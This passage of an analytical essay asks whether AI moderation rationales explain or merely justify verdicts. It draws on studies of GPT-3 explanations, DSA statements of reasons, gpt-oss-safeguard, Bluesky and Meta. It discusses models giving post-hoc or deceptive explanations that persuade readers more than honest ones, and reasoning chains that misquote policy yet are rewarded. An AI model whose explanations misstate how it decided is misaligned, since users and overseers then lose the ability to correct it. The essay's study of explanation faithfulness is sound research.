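Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested text that was pure justification. They took 100 tweets and told GPT-3 to explain why each was hateful, and separately why it was not. GPT-3 therefore had its verdict before it wrote anything, and for every tweet one of the two verdicts was wrong. The researchers recruited 2,400 people in the United States, who rated how hateful the tweets were from 1 to 5:

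| Average hatefulness rating | No explanation | Argument for "hateful" | Argument for "not hateful" | Both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-hateful tweets | 3.16 | 3.64 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
| Hateful tweets | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.57 | 3.97 |

For non-hateful tweets, readers found the argument for the wrong verdict more persuasive than the argument for the right one (3.37 against 3.03 out of 5). A platform that used these ratings to choose between rationales would have chosen the wrong verdict. Readers' ratings hardly changed when they saw both arguments, which fits Sekwenz and colleagues' result. Some guards, such as ARBITER, already write an argument for each label, so a platform could show moderators both.

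The paper also reports that explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets, but this figure is less reliable than the shift in ratings. A tweet counted as misclassified if the majority of three people who read an explanation disagreed with the majority of three others who saw none. For example, one tweet suggested banning Nazis before worrying about the writer's own tweets. It was rated 2, 2 and 4 without an explanation, and 4, 1 and 4 with an argument that it was hateful. The majority changed, but two groups of three people could easily differ this much by chance. A second group without explanations would have shown how many labels change even when nobody sees an explanation.

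Readers shown both arguments also have more to read. When GPT-3 reasoned step by step, the two arguments together averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 readers did not scroll far enough to see them in full. Excluding those readers reduced the number of misclassified tweets.

### What readers want from a rationale

*Is Explanation All You Need?* (Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 15 people who work in AI. They first rated how useful and trustworthy they expected explanations of abusive language to be, then read examples from four language models and rated them again. Ratings fell by 47.78% for usefulness and 64.32% for trustworthiness. The models were small or are now old, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about current ones. The participants also rejected 38.55% of the reference explanations, which came from human annotations.

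Eleven of the 15 participants wanted an explanation to fit human reasoning, and only three wanted it to fit the model's reasoning. If other readers have the same preference, high ratings mainly reflect plausibility.

Users whose posts have been removed read rationales too. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025 and tracked what the users did afterwards. Users were more likely to keep posting within the rules, and less likely to withdraw, after messages from bots than after messages from human moderators or shared team accounts. Longer explanations were associated with less rule-breaking after routine violations but could backfire after serious ones. These are correlations, and communities that rely on bots may differ in other ways.

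Zhou and colleagues used keywords in the message sent to the user to identify the reason for each removal. If a bot removed a post because of one word but cited an unrelated rule, they would have recorded the cited rule as the reason. The study can therefore link users' later behaviour to the wording of a rationale, but not to its faithfulness.

### An experiment that could detect faithfulness

The two classifiers imagined at the start both flag "Artists are parasites" with the sentence "This post dehumanises a protected group", which explains one classifier's decision but is a post-hoc justification of the other's. Moderators who see that verdict and sentence have no reason to treat the post differently depending on which classifier produced them, so their speed, accuracy and trust would be the same on average. Researchers have to ask about the classifier as well as the post to detect the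 difference.

They could build both classifiers, so that they know what causes each verdict, and ask moderators to predict the verdicts on new posts:

| New post | Flags the word "parasites" | Treats artists as a protected group |
|---|---|---|
| "Parasites live in the gut" | flagged | not flagged |
| "Artists are vermin" | not flagged | flagged |

A moderator who believes the stated rationale would predict both verdicts correctly for the second classifier and incorrectly for the first. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used a similar test with language models as the readers. Running the classifier shows which predictions are correct, so nobody has to rate faithfulness subjectively.

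A second experiment could measure whether faithful rationales help moderators catch mistakes. It would take rationales of known but differing faithfulness from real systems and show them with both right and wrong verdicts. Part of the design could come from *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), in which 1,192 people rated how far they believed true and false headlines before and after seeing GPT-3's verdicts. Some of them saw the verdicts without explanations, which separates the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict. Systems that gave deceptive explanations were more convincing than those that gave honest ones. But GPT-3 wrote both kinds of explanation the same way, by completing a sentence such as "This is false because", so although the honest explanations were true about the headlines, there is no reason to think they were more faithful.

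The difference in moderators' accuracy between faithful rationales and persuasive justifications also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moderators decide correctly 90% of the time when the verdict is right, whichever rationale they read. When the verdict is wrong, they decide correctly 70% of the time with a faithful rationale, because it exposes the mistake, and 45% of the time with a persuasive justification. If one verdict in ten is wrong, overall accuracy is 88% with faithful rationales and 85.5% with justifications, a gap that a small study could miss. If half are wrong, the figures are 80% and 67.5%.

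## The reasons that platforms state for their decisions

Users of real platforms read whatever reason the platform sends them, whereas researchers controlled what people read in the experiments on moderators. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out what the platform's reason must contain.

### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the DSA applies when a hosting service removes or demotes a user's content, cuts off payments or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The service must then send the user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons, with a few exceptions, such as for deceptive bulk advertising. The statement must include at least:

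- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long
- the "facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision"
- any use of automated means in taking the decision, including whether they detected the content
- the law or contract term that the service relies on, and why it considers the content to break it
- the user's options for redress

The statement must also be as precise as is reasonably possible, and it must let the user make effective use of those options.

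The first imagined classifier can help show whether this is a causal explanation. It removes "Immigrants are parasites" solely because of the word "parasites". Suppose the platform correctly states that the post dehumanises people for their immigration status.

The statement satisfies the fourth item, which concerns how the post relates to the rule. Whether it satisfies the second is less clear, because "relied on in taking the decision" refers to how the decision was actually made. On a strict reading, the platform relied on a score that one word had raised, and it must disclose that. On a looser reading, the platform is the decision-maker, the classifier is its tool, and the facts relied on are those the platform is prepared to defend.

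The looser reading fits the rest of the article better. The same wording covers decisions by human moderators, whose thoughts nobody can inspect, and the required level of detail depends on what a user needs to seek redress. Even on this reading, a platform must describe its procedure truthfully. If a classifier removed the post and the statement described a human review, the statement would breach the third item even if it gave a good justification for the removal. Article 17 therefore seems to require a supported justification and a true account of the procedure, but not an account of the classifier's computation. This is an argument from the wording, and a court could still adopt the strict reading.

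EU data protection law comes closer to requiring a causal explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer had been refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that a person in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. But that right covers only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it may not apply to the removal of a single post.

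### What the public record can show

All but the smallest online platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to the European Commission's public DSA Transparency Database. The submission form has fields for the ground of the decision, the facts, an explanation, and whether the detection and the decision were automated. The database does not contain the posts, so a researcher usually can't check whether a reason is true of the post, let alone whether it describes what the classifier did.

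Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, audited 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. The platforms only partly followed the database's structure, and many of the records were inconsistent, X's most of all. Kaushal, Van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, examined 131 million statements from November 2023. They found some gains in transparency but concluded that compliance remained a problem because the database gives platforms a lot of discretion over what they report.

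Audits like these can catch a platform that misreports its procedure, for example by describing decisions as manual when its other reports describe them as automated. But they can't distinguish explanations from post-hoc justifications. If a platform sends the same paragraph to everyone whose post it judges to break a certain rule, the database will contain identical statements whether the classifier applied that rule or reacted to one word.

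In July 2024, an Amsterdam court found that X had breached Article 17 of the DSA by limiting the visibility of a Dutch user's account without giving a sufficiently specific reason. The Commission's early enforcement dealt mostly with related duties. In October 2025, it reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned paid verification badges, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data. None of these cases depended on whether a stated reason matched a classifier's computation.

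### What released models can supply

A platform can pass on a faithful reason only if its system produces one. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning model that anyone can download. It takes a policy and a piece of content, writes a chain of thought, and returns a verdict. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers can review the chain of thought to understand how the model reaches its decisions.

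OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the chains of thought can include hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the developer supplied. OpenAI did not directly reward or penalize their wording during training, partly so that people could use them to study how the model reasons. This removes one incentive for reasoning that merely looks good, but it doesn't ensure that the verdict depends on the reasoning. For Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind the released models, OpenAI began by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. Under such a scheme, a chain that misquotes the policy but reaches the expert's verdict earns the full reward.

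Users are unlikely to see the model's chain of thought. The model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* describes the raw reasoning as meant for developers and safety practitioners, not the general public. A platform that wants text for users can ask for a short rationale in the final output. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the nonprofit ROOST, recommends having the model "decide, then justify briefly" for this purpose. In the guide's sample output, the rationale follows the verdict: "Content compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing."

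The model has already written its chain of thought, so this rationale could accurately summarize it. The rationale could also be a new argument for the verdict, and a user who sees only the rationale can't tell which it is. The guide also claims that asking for a rationale makes the model reason more carefully. If so, the request can change the verdict even though the rationale comes afterwards.

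The cited rule may also be wrong. OpenAI tested the models with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the right label for every policy. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of inputs and GPT-5 with reasoning on 43.2%, so both got at least one policy wrong on more than half of the inputs.

OpenAI also advises developers to run small, fast classifiers first and send only the relevant content to the reasoning model. The reasoning model's rationale doesn't cover that first step. If two users post the same insult in slightly different words, the first classifier may forward only one of the posts. The rationale can accurately describe why the reasoning model flagged that post, but not why the other was never forwarded.

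*Railz-R*, a guard model with fewer than a billion parameters, names the violated category before it writes any reasoning. Its developers call that reasoning "a post-hoc justification of a verdict-first decision".

#### A classifier that writes nothing

PolicyLM-1.7B, from the company Musubi, avoids the problem by writing no reason. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes it as a "decision model", which reads a policy and returns a score from 0 to 1 for each category in a single pass. It is fast enough for live chat, whereas models that write their answers take seconds per check. As with LeanGuard, the platform has to find a written reason elsewhere.

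The simplest reason a platform can state is the name of the category with the highest score. Its accuracy depends on how the system turns scores into a verdict. Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, a guide to an earlier and smaller version, describes two modes. When a developer supplies custom categories, the model flags a text if the highest category score passes a threshold, so naming that category correctly reports the last step. With the built-in categories, the verdict depends on a separate score for overall harm. In the guide's example, a question about making a bomb scores 0.91 for overall harm and 0.44 for violence. A notice that said "removed for violence" would cite a score that did not determine the verdict.

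The smaller model also decides mostly from the content, not from a close reading of each clause of the policy, so developers who edit one rule can't count on the verdict to change. If a platform used this model and quoted a clause to the user, the clause could justify the verdict well, but there would be little reason to believe that it had produced the verdict. The larger model may follow individual clauses better.

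A platform could instead have a language model write a reason from the post and the verdict, as in the first imagined classifier. Because PolicyLM is fast, a more faithful option would be to rerun it with different words replaced and report the words whose replacement changes the verdict.

#### An exact record of the last step

Bluesky, a social media platform, already uses a system whose last step anyone can inspect. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bluesky sends images to Hive, a commercial classifier that returns scores for 128 classes. Fixed rules in Bluesky's public code then turn these scores into labels. For example, an image gets the label "self-harm" if its self-harm score is at least 0.96.

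Bluesky could therefore state exactly which score triggered a label. That explanation would be faithful but of little use to the user, because it would not identify what in the image had raised the score. The system also misses many unsafe posts. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, people judged 27 unsafe. Bluesky's full system, including its human moderators, caught about three of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google language model that can also read images, caught about 18 when given Bluesky's policy. A platform that switched to such a model would find many more violations but lose the exact record of which score triggered each label.

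### What Meta has disclosed

Meta began such a switch in 2026. In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI to find and remove severe violations, such as scams and illegal content. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the company would also rely less on outside firms for moderation and had started testing tools built on large language models. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta said it was beginning to deploy the new systems.

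The figures from Meta's early tests concern accuracy. daily.dev's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems* reports that in these tests the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams, cut error rates by more than 60% and stopped about 5,000 scam attempts a day. People would still oversee high-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

The later figures are more modest. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes Meta as saying that the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. If human reviewers were wrong a hypothetical 10% of the time, the AI would be wrong 8.7% of the time. According to the same article, Meta employees told *The Guardian* that the systems struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users now find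 it harder to get a mistake corrected. Meta rejected the criticism and pointed out that users can appeal.

Even complete accuracy figures would not show where the reason in a user's notice comes from. The model that made the decision or a second model could write it, or the platform could pick a template.

### Why rule citations fit both accounts

When a model quotes the policy, its explanation seems better than a template because anyone can check the quotation. Majumdar and colleagues collected such quotations with ModerationBench, their set of 4,000 Bluesky posts. They divided Bluesky's policy into 177 rules, including definitions of each label, general principles and detailed exceptions, then asked models to label posts and quote the parts of the policy behind each label.

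They compared how often two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, cited each rule on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. They did the same for Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both models ranked the rules identically by how often they cited them:

| Models | Correlation when verdicts agree | Correlation when verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
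| Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Majumdar and colleagues interpret the lower correlations as differences in how the models judge posts under the policy. This makes sense if the citations explain the verdicts, because models should usually reach the same verdict on a post when they apply the same rules to it, and disagree more often when they apply different ones.

But post-hoc justifications would produce the same pattern. If each model labeled a post on a general impression and then searched the policy for support, the verdicts alone would determine whether their citations match. Two models that chose "rude" would both cite the definition of "rude". If one chose "rude" and the other "safe", the first would cite the definition and the second an exception, such as the one for crude language that attacks nobody.

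The rules that the models never cited are equally ambiguous evidence. Gemma 4 cited 88 rules and left 50.3% uncited, while Qwen 3.5 cited 93 and left 47.5% uncited. Both models cited 75 of the same rules, and neither cited 40.1%. A model that applied the policy to reach its decision and a model that justified its decision afterwards would both leave many rules uncited, because the policy also covers matters such as copyright and ban evasion, and the researchers chose posts with nine other kinds of label.

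The way the researchers collected the citations gives some reason to suspect that the models were justifying their labels afterwards. The researchers asked for the citations in a later turn, after the model had given its label. They also told the model not to describe its reasoning process and to state "only the justification" for its conclusion. Some of the models had reasoned before choosing a label, so their citations could still reflect that reasoning.

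Majumdar and colleagues ran the models with different parts of the policy, and 95% to 96% of a model's verdicts stayed the same, which suggests that many detailed rules were not needed. If a model cites a detailed rule but gives the same verdict when the rule is missing from its instructions, the verdict did not depend on reading that rule. However, many of the unchanged verdicts may have been on plainly harmless posts, where no detailed rule matters.

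The policy text had some effect, since adding the detailed rules roughly halved how often models flagged random posts. But flagging can halve while most verdicts stay the same. If a model flags 8% of posts without the detailed rules and 4% with them, as few as 4% of its verdicts have changed.

Small changes to the experiment would help separate the two accounts. Before asking Gemma for citations, a researcher could replace its label in the conversation with Qwen's. If Gemma then cited the rules Qwen had cited, the label alone would be enough to produce the citations. The researcher could also delete the cited rule and ask for a new verdict, much as the DECO study changed the criterion while keeping the text. An unchanged verdict would be evidence against the citation as an explanation, unless another rule covered the same content.

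Human judgement can't settle which model's reasons are better. Two of the researchers reviewed the posts on which Gemma and Qwen disagreed, and chose the better verdict and, separately, the better support from the policy. Their agreement was only fair on both questions (0.27 and 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). For example, Gemma called a crude post that insulted both Christ and the reader intolerant because it targeted Christian beliefs, while Qwen called it rude because of its language. One reviewer accepted both verdicts and both sets of citations. A platform could give the person who wrote the post either reason, with proper support from its policy.

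### What users are owed

In *Content Moderation by LLM*, Huang (2024) uses posts like that one to argue that accuracy is the wrong main standard for language models in moderation. Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer, which in practice is another human judgement, and people reasonably disagree about hard cases. Huang points out that the US Supreme Court decided 43 free speech cases in 20 years, with dissents in 26 and a five-to-four split in seven. Forcing a single answer on a global platform would also impose one set of values on users from many cultures.

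Huang proposes judging language models by how much they contribute to a platform's legitimacy, meaning whether users have good grounds to accept its power over their speech. Legitimacy depends on accurate, fast and transparent decisions in easy cases, and on good reasons and a fair process in which users can take part in hard ones. Huang therefore considers the models most useful for sorting hard cases from easy ones, writing explanations, giving human reviewers context and helping users participate. Their advantage in accuracy matters less, because they are slow and expensive for easy cases and hard cases have no agreed answer.

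Huang is right that an accuracy score is of little use for a post on which careful reviewers disagree. But either verdict is also easiest to justify well on such posts. A user could receive a well-argued reason for a removal from a system that would have produced an equally good reason for leaving the post up.

A court that publishes its reasons comes under pressure to follow them in later cases. A platform's reasons can similarly support its legitimacy if they constrain its later decisions. If a platform removes a post for "targeting a protected group with a dehumanising comparison", it should also remove similar posts about other protected groups and leave up the post about artists. A classifier that reacts to the word "parasites" will break that pattern, however convincing its notices are. Users have little basis for accepting a platform's decisions if its stated reasons never predict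 what it does next.

#### When an appeal needs the real grounds

How much a user needs to know the classifier's real grounds depends on who hears the appeal. A human reviewer who considers the post afresh can correct a mistake without knowing what the classifier computed. For that appeal, the user needs to know which rule the platform invokes and which words it objects to, and an accurate justification provides both. Article 20 of the DSA supports this kind of review by forbidding large platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means.

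A user who wants to avoid another removal also needs to know the real reason for the first. If the notice cites an insult but the classifier flagged the post because of the user's dialect, the user may rewrite the post politely and have it removed again.

A platform's real grounds for a decision matter most when a mistake affects many people. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) mentions leaked documents showing that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. Each affected user could have shown that their post did not support terrorism. But hundreds of successful appeals would not have revealed what triggered the deletions, and the algorithms could have kept deleting similar posts.

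York and McSherry write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. Its eight recommendations include calls for companies to disclose when and how they use automation, audit their systems regularly for bias, and let users appeal to human moderators with added context. Under these proposals, companies wouldn't have to explain what caused every removal. Moderators would correct individual decisions on appeal, and auditors would look for the patterns behind them. This is workable, but the auditors need access to the system itself, because the notices alone may contain only justifications.

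Few outsiders have such access, but the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, does. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced the Board's inquiry into language models in moderation, which opened in October 2026. The inquiry draws on early, confidential access to Meta's new system, and its report will offer guidance to the whole industry.

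The Board lists better explanations for users as a possible benefit of language models and hallucination as a risk. It invited public comments on six topics, including how to make AI enforcement more transparent to users, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit the systems. None of the six is directly about whether the reason a user receives must match what produced the decision, but the topic of testing could include this question. The Board could ask Meta to check whether changing the feature cited in a notice also changes the verdict.
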